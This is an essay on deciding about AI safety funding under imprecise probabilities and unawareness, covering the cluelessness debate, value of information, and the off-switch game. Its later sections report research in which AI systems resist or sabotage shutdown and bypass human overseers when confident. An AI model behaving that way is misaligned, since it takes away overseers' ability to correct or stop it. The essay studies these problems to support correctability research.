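|---|---|---|
| Reliability research | 2.3 | 5.6 |
| Outside testing | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| Joint project | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Health programme | 0 | 0 |

The break-even weight falls inside the range, so maximality can't rank the first two options. Maximin favours testing, which never scores below 3.4. Minimax regret favours reliability research, whose maximum regret is 1.4, compared with 2.2 for testing. This reverses the result for the testing grant, where maximin was the rule that went against testing.

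The funder can still draw two firm conclusions. First, both safety options beat the health programme at every weight in the range, even if she gives all the remaining weight to takeover avoidance, the specification under which reliability research scores −4. Her uncertainty therefore affects only which safety work to fund. Second, the joint project, which improves reliability and pays for some outside tests, beats both of those options at every weight between a sixth and two thirds. If she can find a project like that, she and her trustees can fund it without agreeing on the weights.

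### Could imprecision defeat the general case?

Greaves and MacAskill consider whether imprecise probabilities undermine their argument that improving the far future matters most. They take no position on whether rational people may, or must, have imprecise beliefs, but work out how pessimistic someone would need to be to reject it. Suppose you expected only 10¹⁴ future people, put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.001%, and thought $1 billion would remove only 0.001% of that risk. Safety spending would save 0.001 lives per $100, fewer than malaria bednets save.

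They regard those beliefs as unreasonable. They also make the much bolder claim that no reasonable set of probability functions would contain them, although they admit that this is less clear. Under maximality, a single function in the set that represents such beliefs is enough to stop the funder preferring safety work to bednets.

The reply also has a gap, because their pessimist still thinks safety spending does a very small amount of good, while a set might also contain a probability function under which it does harm, as in the funder's example when p is 0.25. With 10¹⁴ future people at stake, a net increase in risk of one in a billion would mean the loss of 100,000 lives in expectation, so counting the far future widens the range at both ends. Elsewhere Greaves and MacAskill say it would be "overly pessimistic to insist" that AI safety funding is no more likely to succeed than to be counterproductive.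 That is fair, but a funder with imprecise beliefs only fails to rule this out.

Governments face this problem even if they ignore the far future and the chance of backfire. Assumptions about how much $1 billion reduces an American's risk of death range from Jones's 1 in 9 million to Greaves and MacAskill's 1 in 100,000, and spending breaks even at 1 in 3.4 million. If these are the ends of the range, the first billion loses about $0.6 billion at one end and gains $33 billion at the other. Maximality permits a government to spend the money or not, maximin rules out spending, and minimax regret strongly favours it. The regret argument is quite persuasive here because not spending could be a much larger mistake than spending, but it depends on the figure of 1 in 100,000 being credible.

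### Ambiguity aversion

Some people avoid options whose probabilities they can't state, even when the expected value looks good. In the standard example, from Daniel Ellsberg, one urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second contains red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whichever colour wins the prize. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain this. If you prefer the first urn when betting on red, you should think the second has less than a 50% chance of producing red. If you also prefer the first when betting on black, you should think the same about black, but the two chances must add up to 100%.

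Ambiguity aversion, the preference for known probabilities, seems to favour bednets over AI safety, because the evidence on bednets comes from field studies while the evidence on catastrophe is mostly guesswork. One of Greaves and MacAskill's two replies is that ambiguity aversion is irrational. They describe this as a fairly widespread consensus and cite philosophers who disagree, but they add no argument of their own.

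In their first reply, Greaves and MacAskill distinguish ambiguity about the difference a donor makes from ambiguity about how the world turns out. They think an altruist should care about the second. Suppose you already hold a ticket that pays $100 if the second urn produces red, and you can add a bet on black from either urn. If you choose the second urn again, you will get $100 whatever happens. The new bet is ambiguous by itself, but it removes all the ambiguity from your position. Greaves and MacAskill point out that the risk of extinction is already extremely ambiguous, and they see no reason to think that work to reduce it adds to the ambiguity.

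The testing grant shows how much this distinction matters. Suppose that testing works when companies would otherwise have been careless, and backfires when they would have been careful but relax after a clean result. Suppose also, again with invented numbers, that the world without testing is worth −20 if companies are careless and 0 if they are careful. The funder still puts the probability of carelessness, p, between 0.25 and 0.7, and the grant still adds 12p − 4. But the expected value of the world now ranges from −14 to −5 without the grant, and from −9.6 to −6 with it. Under maximin she should now fund testing, because it helps most where things would have been worst. Under the Hurwicz rule she should now refuse only if she is optimistic enough to put a weight below about 0.19 on the worst case. Maximality and minimax regret give the same answers as before, since they depend only on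 the differences between options.

Not all safety work acts as insurance in this way. Suppose testing works when the dangers are easy to spot but backfires when they are hidden, and hidden dangers are also what makes the world go badly. If the world without testing is worth 0 in the first case and −20 in the second, the lowest expected value is −15 without the grant and −16 with it, so maximin rejects the grant again. Greaves and MacAskill are therefore right that ambiguity aversion doesn't automatically count against safety spending, but whether it favours a particular project depends on whether the project works in the situations that would otherwise turn out worst.

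### Must probabilities be sharp?

The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2010 that rational people should have a single, or "sharp", probability for every claim. He considers two bets on the same claim, offered one after the other, that together guarantee a profit. Someone with imprecise beliefs may decline both and so miss out on that profit.

A version of the argument applies to the funder. After she turns down the testing grant, a team that monitors AI systems after release applies for funding. Monitoring is most useful if testing would have backfired, so it is worth +8 in that case and −4 if testing works. Its expected value is 8 − 12p, which falls from 5 to −0.4 across her range for p. Maximality permits her to refuse this grant too. But if the values simply add, the two grants together are worth 4 whether or not testing works, so by refusing both she gives up 4 points for certain.

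A funder with a single probability can't make this mistake. The two expected values always add up to 4, so at least one is positive, and she will fund that one. If p is between one third and two thirds, she will fund both.

The simplest answer is for the funder to compare whole plans. Funding both grants is better than funding neither under every function in her set, so maximality forbids her to refuse both if she considers them together. But this doesn't help if the second application arrives unexpectedly after she has declined the first. She can no longer fund both, and monitoring alone may be better or worse than nothing. She could adopt a rule that takes earlier refusals into account, and accept the second grant because she declined the first. Two funders with the same beliefs and the same application would then have different duties because one had declined an earlier grant, which is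 a little odd.

A defender of imprecise probabilities can also argue that imprecision is worth the loss. Maximality permits the funder to refuse both grants but doesn't require it, so she can avoid the loss if she notices the pattern. And although Elga's argument shows the advantage of having a single number, it doesn't establish which number to use. A funder who picks 0.3 will pay only for monitoring, one who picks 0.69 will pay only for testing, and both avoid the certain loss. If neither has any evidence for her figure, each has achieved consistency through what Manski would call incredible certitude. The defender seems to have the better argument when the range is wide and the evidence is poor. When the range is narrow, a single number is so much simpler to use that the loss of honesty hardly matters.

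Elga's pair of bets is more damaging to maximin. If the funder applies maximin to each grant as it arrives, she is required to refuse both, not just permitted to, because the worst case is −1 for one and −0.4 for the other. Troffaes mentions that Teddy Seidenfeld has also criticised maximin for choices made in sequence. Under minimax regret, the funder would accept both grants here, even when considering them separately. A foundation can also avoid the problem by considering both applications in the same round, because none of the five rules then allows it to turn down both.

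## Does unawareness of possible consequences defeat the case?

The funder in the testing example didn't know how likely her grant was to work, but she knew that testing would either work or backfire, and she could put a value on each outcome. Real grants also have consequences that their funders haven't thought of, and others that they can describe only in broad terms. Philosophers call this unawareness. For instance, "AI systems take over" covers both a future in which they kill everyone and one in which they leave people a comfortable part of the galaxy.

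Anthony DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that it undermines the case for AI safety work, along with most other attempts to improve the world as a whole. He published the post on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, the movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. His argument runs roughly as follows:

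1. We haven't conceived of many consequences of our actions, and we understand others only coarsely.
2. The expected value of an action must therefore range over every plausible way of valuing those coarse outcomes.
3. For large-scale projects such as AI safety work, the range is too wide to show that acting is better than doing nothing, or worse.
4. So an impartial concern for all the consequences gives no reason to prefer either.

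Impartial concern here covers everyone's welfare equally, at any time and in any place, including the welfare of AI systems and alien civilisations. *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026), a restatement from a year later, adds that you have impartial grounds for preferring one action to another only if you expect that an idealised version of yourself, able to add up every possible consequence, would give the preferred action the higher expected value.

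### Expected value with coarse outcomes

DiGiovanni calls his replacement for ordinary expected value "unawareness-inclusive expected value". The decision maker lists the outcomes she has thought of and adds a catch-all for everything else. She divides each outcome into more specific versions, gives each version a precise value, and considers a set of probability functions over them. For an option s, each function p in the set gives an expected value

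E(s) = Σ p(w | s) × V(w)

where w stands for a specific version and V(w) for its value. The unawareness-inclusive expected value of s is the set of all these results.

In DiGiovanni's example, AI systems that take over either turn everything within reach into paperclips or leave humans 1% of it. One function gives these outcomes weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.8. If we add invented values of 0 for the first outcome and 10 for the second, a takeover is worth 2 under the first function and 8 under the second. This range would remain even if the funder knew the exact probability of a takeover.

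To compare options, DiGiovanni uses the maximality test, which requires a higher expected value under every function.

He gives two reasons to expect wide ranges. The first is that the possibilities people have thought of are a biased sample. Someone keen to act will tend to think of ways acting helps, while a nervous person will notice dangers. For example, a critic might point out to someone campaigning for the welfare of digital minds that public sympathy could help misaligned AI systems take over. There is no obvious way to work out how much more pessimistic the campaigner should then be about the possibilities that nobody has mentioned.

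The second reason is that finer categories don't remove the problem. Ten yes-or-no questions about the future already produce 1,024 categories, and each would still contain very different futures.

### The AI control example

DiGiovanni applies the method to AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from doing serious damage even if their goals are bad. He considers four kinds of future. In the first three, a civilisation from Earth colonises space after the values of rogue AI systems, fairly benevolent humans or fairly malevolent humans have become permanent. The fourth, Other, covers all remaining possibilities.

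The effect of control work is the change in each future's probability multiplied by that future's value, summed over all four futures. Each cell in the table below gives the change in probability, in percentage points, followed by the future's value, on a scale where a rogue future is worth between 0 and 1.

| Assumption | Rogue | Benevolent | Malevolent | Other | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
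| Benevolent future is very good | −2 × 0.7 | 1 × 2 | 0.1 × −0.2 | 0.9 × 0 | +0.58 |
| Benevolent future is mediocre | −2 × 0.7 | 1 × 0.2 | 0.1 × −0.2 | 0.9 × 0 | −1.22 |
| Control makes Rogue less likely | −0.5 × 0 | 1 × 0.6 | 0.5 × −0.1 | −1 × 0.5 | +0.05 |
| Control makes Rogue more likely | 0.5 × 0 | 1 × 0.6 | 0.5 × −0.1 | −2 × 0.5 | −0.45 |
| Control leaves Other unchanged | −0.2 × 0.1 | 0.2 × 0.6 | 0 × −0.5 | 0 × −0.2 | +0.10 |
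| Control makes Other more likely | −0.2 × 0.1 | 0.04 × 0.6 | 0 × −0.5 | 0.16 × −0.2 | −0.03 |

The first two rows concern what DiGiovanni calls outcome robustness, which is whether success would be good. Barnett's doubts about human control apply here, because an impartial altruist can't assume that humans would make better use of the universe than AI systems. The other four rows concern implementation robustness, which is whether the work has its intended effect without doing more harm elsewhere. For example, control methods might make AI companies complacent about misalignment, or affect the race between them in a way that leads to war.

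For control to break even, Benevolent has to be about twice as good as Rogue, though DiGiovanni presents the first two rows as a question of whether Benevolent is simply better. With the other numbers unchanged, a benevolent future has to be worth 1.42, against 0.7 for a rogue one, because only half of the probability removed from Rogue goes to Benevolent and nearly all the rest goes to futures worth nothing.

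He says he deliberately pulled the numbers "out of thin air", because nobody has grounds for narrower ranges. So the table shows how ranges this wide prevent a verdict, but it isn't evidence that they have to be this wide. For example, his range for the effect on Rogue runs from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 1. Showing that control never raises this risk would rule out one of the three negative rows, but not the other two.

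The same doubt affects the funder's table of specifications. Outside testing beat the health programme by 2 points under takeover avoidance. If the funder can say only that this margin is between −1 and 5 points, testing no longer dominates.

### Does the argument apply to people alive today?

The conclusion applies only to impartial evaluation of all the consequences. DiGiovanni says that rules against dishonesty and virtues such as compassion can still guide action. The main version of Jones's model and most of Shulman and Thornley's calculation concern people alive now, so they don't depend on what happens to the rest of the universe.

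Limiting the argument in this way removes much of the difficulty. For example, a future could score 1 if people now alive survive and 0 if they die, with everyone dying in Rogue and surviving in Benevolent and Malevolent. Given the changes in probability from the table, control then does good in five of the six rows, whatever the chance of surviving in Other. In the remaining row, control makes Rogue more likely, and it does harm if the chance of surviving in Other is above 75%.

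So a government can ignore the question of whether a human future is better than one run by AI, but it still has to ask whether its programme lowers the risk. DiGiovanni accepts that we can trust intuitive judgements about consequences on a given scale if we understand the mechanisms deeply and have succeeded consistently in similar cases. A government has much of this experience with vaccines but none with preventing AI takeovers, although it can learn within a few years whether companies act on test results or become complacent. That evidence could narrow the range of plausible effects on people alive today, but it would hardly help us estimate the value of a future shaped by unknown minds.

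How much a funder gives up by giving priority to some people depends on the funder. A government can defend giving priority to its citizens because it acts on their behalf. A philanthropist who chose AI safety for the sake of future generations would abandon that reason if she gave priority to people alive today, and malaria bednets did better in the earlier comparison when only people alive today counted.

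An altruist might stay impartial but base her decision only on the consequences she can assess, an approach called bracketing. In one version, bottom-up bracketing, she judges whether an option is better or worse for each person, sets aside the people for whom the answer is unclear, and adds up the rest. An essayist writing as Impartial Partially defends this version on the ground that our reasons to help come from particular individuals. According to Aldred and Tremlett (2026, *Results*), DiGiovanni found the defence fairly persuasive but doubted that the method would guide action. Even a donation for bednets seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others. A funder of AI safety has a further problem, because if she can't tell whether a grant lowers a living person's risk, she has to set that person aside too.

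### Is maximality to blame?

That essay shared second place in a competition the forum ran in the summer of 2026 for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. Aldred and Tremlett report 76 entries. The judges were DiGiovanni, Andreas Mogensen and Jesse Clifton. They withheld an additional prize of up to $50,000 because no essay had changed their minds significantly.

Several critics blame maximality. In a short entry for EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), JohannWolfgang objects that the rule depends only on the extremes of a probability range. Suppose you put the chance that a pause in AI development lowers existential risk between 45% and 65%. Maximality lets you support the pause, oppose it or ignore it, just as if you had put the chance at exactly 50%, even though most of your range favours the pause.

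This is a fair criticism of the rule, but it weakens DiGiovanni's argument less than it might seem to. Across the six rows of his table, the largest possible loss from control work is 1.22 and the largest gain is 0.58, so minimax regret rejects control work. If Other is worth 1 instead of 0 in the first two rows, which his ranges allow, the largest gain becomes 1.48 and the largest loss 0.45, so minimax regret accepts it. A more decisive rule's answer here therefore depends on numbers that nobody can justify.

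Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, proposes degrees of justification. He objects that under maximality, a single probability function can eliminate a clear preference if it ranks the options differently from all the others. One of his formulas takes the midpoint of each option's range of expected values, subtracts one midpoint from the other, and divides by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. For the testing grant, which ranged from −1 to 4.4 against 0 for doing nothing, this gives 1.7 ÷ 2.7, or about 0.63 in favour of funding. A few pessimistic probability functions would lower that figure without eliminating the preference.

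Aldred and Tremlett also published the judges' criticisms. Mogensen wasn't sure how to understand a graded answer to whether one option is better than another, which looks like a yes-or-no question. Clifton pointed out that the formula can reverse a preference when the same background consequences are added to both options. In an invented example, option A is worth 3, 0 and 0 under three probability functions, while option B is worth 1 under each. A has the higher midpoint, 1.5 against 1. If an event that neither option affects adds 3 to both under the second function, A becomes 3, 3 and 0, and B becomes 1, 4 and 1. B then has the higher midpoint, 2.5 against 1.5.

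That is a serious defect for an impartial altruist, because her grant doesn't affect most of what happens in the universe. Clifton suggested taking the midpoint of the differences between the two options, which ranks A higher in both cases. But this rule can produce a cycle, ranking A above B, B above C and C above A.

He was more worried that nobody can say where the ranges end. For the testing grant, the midpoint is positive if the possible gain is larger than the possible loss. A funder who has watched how companies use test results might be able to judge whether it is, but it is much harder to see how she could do this for every consequence in the universe.

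### Where does understanding become too coarse?

DiGiovanni's argument requires some point at which our understanding becomes too coarse to support a preference. Jim Buhler explores this question with an imagined train journey in which each station presents a choice a little less clear than the last. The first choice is whether to press a button that is certain to make humanity vanish. The next is whether to stop a superintelligence that hates people from trying to wipe them out. Stopping it might backfire, because humanity could survive the attempt and be more careful afterwards, much as putting out every small forest fire can make a later one worse. Later choices include whether to persuade the American government to take nuclear risks more seriously.

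Most people who disvalue extinction would refuse to press a button that would cause it, so considering all the consequences can sometimes guide a choice. DiGiovanni argues that our understanding of the consequences is too coarse to do so when the comparison seems to depend on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. This test is reasonable, though two people could apply it to the same grant and disagree.

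A vague boundary doesn't refute DiGiovanni, just as the vague boundary of "heap" doesn't show that there are no heaps. Buhler's more experienced passenger gets off well before the first realistic choice. Still, the series of choices does weaken any move from the general argument to a particular grant. DiGiovanni has to show that the grant lies beyond the boundary, and an invented table can't do that. He isn't certain himself, since when asked in the comments on his restatement, he answered that we are "probably" clueless at present about how any two actions compare.

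### Acting as if probabilities were precise

Another shortlisted entrant, Michael Dickens, thinks impartial altruists should make their best guess and act as if it were precise. He argues that unawareness affects every decision, including whether to eat a sandwich, because nobody can list all the ways a sandwich might kill them. If we can decide sensibly about sandwiches, he argues, we can do so when the stakes are cosmic. He adds that geopolitical forecasters do better than chance without a complete list of possibilities, and that mathematicians often sense that a conjecture is true long before they can prove it.

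But people have eaten billions of sandwiches. If sandwiches often killed people in some way nobody had conceived of, the deaths would have shown up, so the record limits how large the unknown danger can be, even if nobody identifies it. Forecasters likewise find out whether they were right, and mathematicians eventually prove some of their conjectures. Nobody, however, has checked a forecast of an action's total effect on the universe. Dickens's examples therefore give much better support for a best guess about whether testing will catch a dangerous system before release than for one about the value of everything that follows.

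Dickens also defends the view that unknown benefits and harms cancel out in expectation. If you know nothing about the contents of two piles, you should expect a scale to balance, even though the piles almost certainly differ in weight. DiGiovanni rejects the comparison for impartial altruism. He says we do have some evidence about the consequences we haven't thought of, because each new discovery should change our view of the rest. That evidence points in different directions, and nobody knows how to weigh it. His reply makes exact cancellation look like a convenient assumption, but it doesn't show that the harms are larger than the benefits.

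A more practical response is to wager that DiGiovanni is wrong. If he is right, impartial altruism gives no reason against AI safety spending, so a funder may as well act on the possibility that he isn't. This works well for someone whose only value is impartial altruism, but DiGiovanni points out that most people have others. A funder with a duty to help people nearby, for example, could be neglecting it for the sake of the wager. The wager also leaves open how she should choose between causes, since, as he adds, it matters where his argument goes wrong. If she may ignore effects she can't assess, she should arguably favour near-term causes, but if best guesses are legitimate, she should include as many remote considerations as she can.

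### More options than acting and doing nothing

Elliott Thornley, Shulman's co-author on the cost-benefit case for governments, won first prize. In part of his essay, he accepts imprecise probabilities but disputes that DiGiovanni's conclusion follows from them. Some options, such as the coin bet that paid 2.35 either way, are not the best under any probability function. Under standard assumptions, for each such option, some lottery between other options is better under every function. An impartial altruist therefore has a reason to reject some options.

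Clifton called the argument "really neat", according to Aldred and Tremlett, but he wasn't sure that anyone could identify such options in practice. The remaining options may also have very little support. Working for a fairly responsible AI company could be the best choice under one function and terrible under another that favours campaigning for a pause. A funder could use Thornley's method to discard a grant that is never the best use of her money, but she would still have to choose between outside testing and doing nothing if each were best under some function.

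Another reply on the forum separates exploration from intervention. Its author agrees that we know too little to steer the future, but thinks we can still study how AI systems work and build early-warning measures. Unlike doing nothing, exploration might reveal what we have missed, and researchers can keep its costs small. But exploration also has side effects, so the value of learning needs a separate argument. A study of how AI systems work may help companies build more powerful ones, and a fruitless search still uses up money and talent. DiGiovanni adds that even if further thought led you to a project that was better than doing nothing, that project might not be better than what you would have done without the extra thought.

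In an older forum discussion, one participant made a simpler case for research, using a board game as an analogy. Two equally skilled teams receive the rulebook an hour before play. One studies it, and the other throws it away and watches television. You would bet on the first team, even though it has had no feedback on its plans. The participant argued that, in the same way, having a researcher consider what happens if a stray error flips the sign of an AI system's goal must be better in expectation than having nobody consider it.

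The comparison makes a benefit plausible, but it doesn't show that the expected effect is positive. A board game's rules define winning, and an hour's study changes only the team's preparation. A safety researcher may be unsure what would count as winning, and people will also use her published results for other purposes. The same participant made a more careful claim, that some research helps under certain plausible beliefs and does no harm under any plausible belief. A grant for such research would dominate doing nothing if the funder could show that the research was harmless, but unawareness makes this difficult to show.

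## When is it better to pay for learning or for keeping options open?

The board-game argument for research left out what research costs. Whether an answer is worth paying for depends on what the funder would do differently once she had it. In a simple case, she can calculate the most she should pay.

Of her two original safety options, reliability research scores 10, 2 and −4 under task reliability, social judiciousness and takeover avoidance, while outside testing scores 3, 6 and 2. These scores are illustrative, as are the other invented numbers in the worked examples below. Suppose exactly one of the three specifications is correct and she gives each a weight of one third. If she has to choose now, she funds testing, which has the higher expected score, 3.67.

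Now suppose she could learn the correct specification before awarding the grant. If it turned out to be task reliability, she would fund reliability research and score 10. Otherwise she would fund testing and score 6 or 2. Before she hears the answer, her expected score is

(10 + 6 + 2) ÷ 3 = 6

The difference, 2.33 points, is the value of perfect information. Considering this grant alone, she should give up at most that much for research on the criterion, because research can at best identify the correct criterion with certainty.

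### Which questions are worth answering?

The funder would gain the same 2.33 points by learning only whether task reliability was the correct specification. If it was, she would fund reliability research and score 10. If it wasn't, she would fund testing, which averages 4 across the other two equally weighted specifications, compared with −1 for reliability research. Her expected score would again be 6. Learning which of the other two was correct wouldn't change what she funds, because testing is the better choice under both.

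| What she learns before choosing | Expected score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.67 | 0 |
| Which specification is correct | 6 | 2.33 |
| Only whether task reliability is correct | 6 | 2.33 |
| Only whether takeover avoidance is correct | 4.67 | 1 |
| Only whether social judiciousness is correct | 4 | 0.33 |
| Which of the last two to rule out, with task reliability still at one third | 3.67 | 0 |

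Settling the dispute in the bottom row might contribute greatly to ethics, but it would not help with this grant.

Real studies can also be wrong. Suppose one reports whether task reliability is correct, and has an 80% chance of being right whether the true answer is yes or no. A positive report would raise the weight on task reliability from one third to two thirds, above the 42% at which reliability research becomes a better choice than testing. The study is then worth 1.2 points. If its accuracy were below about 59%, it would be worth nothing, because the funder would choose testing even after a positive report.

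Research on what counts as aligned behaviour is worth funding only if some possible finding would change a decision. The same research can inform several decisions, though, which spreads its cost. If ten grants posed the same choice, perfect information would be worth up to 23 points, so a government making many grants has more reason to fund the research than a donor making one. A good compromise option makes the research less valuable. The joint project, with scores of 8, 5 and 1, has an expected score of 4.67 without any research, which reduces the value of perfect information to 1.33 points.

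In general, the value of learning is

Σ P(E) × max E[f | E] − max E[f]

where E stands for each possible finding, f for each option, and E[f] for the expected value of that option. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this is never negative if learning is free, since you can always ignore what you learn. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, sets out what the proof requires. You have to maximise expected value, and you have to be certain that you will revise your probabilities by the standard rule when evidence arrives. The result can fail for people who pay special attention to the worst case or whose probabilities are imprecise.

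For example, suppose a grant has a 50% chance of gaining 12 points and a 50% chance of losing 10. It gains 1 point on average, so even a funder who uses maximin accepts it. An expert then offers a free prediction of whether the grant will succeed, but the funder has no idea how reliable he is. If he might be anything from always right to always wrong, then after either prediction the chance of success could be anything from 0 to 1, and under maximin she would refuse the grant. She can foresee this, so she would rather not hear the prediction. This seems to count more against maximin than against listening to experts.

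### Choices that can't be reversed

Information that arrives after an irreversible choice can't improve that choice. The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) brought this problem into the analysis of land use in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Fisher (1997) restates their model in its simplest form in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. In the model, the owner of a valley can develop it now or leave it and decide again in the next period. Development is permanent. Nobody yet knows whether development will be better than preservation in the long run, but everyone will know by the start of the next period.

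Suppose development yields 2 points more than preservation in the first period, and either 10 more or 8 less in the second, with equal probability. Waiting is better, because an owner who waits will develop only if the news is good. She gets 10 half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 5. Developing at once yields an average of 3, with 2 from the first period and 1 from the second. An analyst who works with averages would still recommend developing at once, because both figures are positive.

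The analyst went wrong by treating the owner as if she had to settle the second period today. On that assumption, waiting is worth only 1 point. The missing 4 points are the option value:

E[max(B, 0)] − max(E[B], 0)

where B is the second-period benefit of development over preservation. The result is never negative, and it doesn't depend on any dislike of risk. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, simply replaced uncertain future benefits with their averages. He also stresses that option value requires both learning and flexibility. There is no point in postponing the decision if no news will come, and news doesn't help if the valley is already under concrete.

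### The off-switch game

The same formula appears in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which models why an AI system might let people switch it off. In the game, a robot has a plan worth U to a human. The robot aims to do what is best for her, but it doesn't know U, which may be negative. It can carry out the plan, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the plan and let her decide. She knows U, and stops the plan if U is negative. Deferring to her therefore has an expected value of E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than max(E[U], 0), the expected value of the better of acting alone and switching off.

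Suppose a plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Carrying it out is worth −2 on average, so a robot that couldn't ask would do better to switch itself off. If a well-informed person can stop the plan, they will block the harmful version, and the expected value is 6.

Asking is less useful when the robot is already confident. Neth illustrates this with an assistant, Rob, who is thinking of booking an expensive hotel for Alice. If the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, booking at once is worth 10 on average and asking her first is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5.

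Neth points out that Rob might mishear Alice. With only half a point at stake in the second range, it would be better not to ask if Rob confused yes and no more than about 1.2% of the time. The plan worth +10 or −20 is much more uncertain, so the human could give the wrong answer up to 43% of the time before asking became worse than switching off.

The guarantee that deferring is never worse holds only if the human knows whether the plan is good for her and answers accordingly, the robot cares only about her good, and asking has no drawbacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. They also warn that a robot with another way to learn what people want might disable its off switch, learn what they want that way, and then decide for itself what to do.

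The human must also know everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption and give an example about deleting files. The human knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system. The assistant knows whether the code it has been given suits the old system or the new one. Each combination is equally likely, and running the code has these values:

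| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human's best policy is to say yes only on the new system, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. An assistant that shares her goals perfectly can therefore have a reason to act without asking her. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the human more information never reduces what the pair can achieve, but it can make the assistant defer less often. A funder who pays for better tools for human overseers can't assume that the tools will make AI systems defer more.

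### Fallible people and forced choices

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Alessio Benavoli, Alessandro Facchini and Marco Zaffalon extend the game so that the system estimates what a person values from her past choices. She sometimes chooses wrongly, mostly when two options are close in value. They prove that this system defers to her only if it represents its uncertainty about what she values.

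If the system is certain that a plan is good, it sees no benefit in asking its human overseer, only the risk that she will reject the plan by mistake. The certainty doesn't have to be justified, so an overconfident system will bypass her just as a well-informed one would. Uncertainty alone doesn't ensure that the system will ask. It may be unsure what she values and still conclude that her mistakes would do more harm than her knowledge would do good.

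Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which a system learned from 30 error-prone choices. A system that kept only its single best estimate never deferred, but systems that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes did, even when they used rough approximations. The simulations illustrate the theory but don't show that current AI systems reason this way. Neth notes that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility.

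If consulting a person carries any penalty, a system without uncertainty never does it, even when that person never makes mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who want to remain in charge shouldn't penalise a system for consulting them. A company that trains its assistant to stop bothering users could also be weakening human oversight.

Benavoli and colleagues also show that a perfectly rational person can seem irrational when she has to pick one of two options that she can't compare. For example, she may value both frankness and kindness in a letter, with the balance between them shifting a little from day to day. She might then pick the frank draft on Monday and the kind one on Tuesday. If a system assumes she has a single standard, one of those choices looks like a mistake. A system without uncertainty then has a reason to bypass her.

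One recommendation is to let people say that two options are incomparable. In the model behind it, deferring to a rational person who can give that answer is never worse than acting without her. Developers could add the answer to their surveys at little expense, although learning several standards from someone's choices is harder than learning one.

### Paying to keep AI systems correctable

Correction is attractive to a funder who doesn't know which specification is right, because it limits the damage from a wrong guess. Suppose a company will carry out the plan worth +10 or −20 whatever the funder does. Let q be the chance that people stop the plan if it is harmful, and assume they never stop it if it is good. Its expected value is then

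0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 × (1 − q) = 8q − 2

Each 10-percentage-point increase in q adds 0.8 points. Raising q also makes it less urgent to get the specification right in advance. If nobody can stop the plan (q = 0), raising the probability that it is good from 0.6 to 0.7 adds 3 points. If q is 0.9, the same improvement adds only 1.2 points. Work on correction can therefore partly replace agreement about what aligned behaviour is.

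However, we can't assume that an AI system will let us correct it. Thornley (2024) proves in *The shutdown problem* that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause their shutdown button being pressed, even when they must give something up to do so. There is already some evidence of a problem in practice. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which several leading 2025 models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

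A funder could pay for research on possible solutions. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. Combined with other conditions, this would make an agent ignore how likely it is to stay on for longer or shorter periods. Benavoli and colleagues would give a shutdown instruction strict priority over every other task, so that no amount of progress elsewhere could justify ignoring the instruction. They leave how to build such a system to future work.

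People with very different specifications of aligned behaviour could value research on keeping AI systems correctable, since each may want to correct a system that goes wrong. But in the off-switch game, U is the value of the AI's plan to the person at the switch, who may be a dictator. So the funder has to ask who holds the switch, and may need to pay for limits on that person's power.

### Might people use the option badly?

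Some people argue for preventing extinction so that humanity can decide later whether its future is worth having. A forum essay, *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, replies that people in a terrible future would probably lack the ability or motivation to decide well. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* accepts this point, though it supports preventing extinction for other reasons. It argues that most of the expected harm lies in futures where indifferent or malicious agents are in control, and concludes that the option to decide later has little value.

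The same problem affects correction, because q in the formula above is the chance that people stop the plan when it is harmful, which may be very different from how often the switch works in routine tests. Suppose a switch works in 95% of tests but would work only 10% of the time if a system were concealing a serious fault. Using the test figure for q, the funder might value the plan at 5.6 points when it was worth −1.2. She should pay for tests under the conditions in which people would most need the switch.

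The objection is less serious over short periods. The people who might switch off a system next year are much like those paying for the switch today, and they can practise using it. Over longer periods, the option may disappear. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that values and institutions might become locked in this century and shape civilisation indefinitely. If so, the funder should give little weight to choices that only later generations could make, and more weight to preventing lock-in.

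### Can anyone learn a disputed criterion?

The value of 2.33 points for perfect information assumed that one specification was correct and that research could reveal it. If the parties dispute the criterion, the equal weights only give each party a say, and declaring task reliability correct would amount to ignoring the parties who favour other criteria.

Some learning is still useful. A study could show whether outside testing makes a takeover less likely, which would change the scores but not the weights. Mediators could find out which compromises the parties would accept. The joint project raises the equal-weight score by 1 point without anyone changing their ethical views. When the dispute is about values, paying people to design similar projects may do more good than paying for another theory of alignment.

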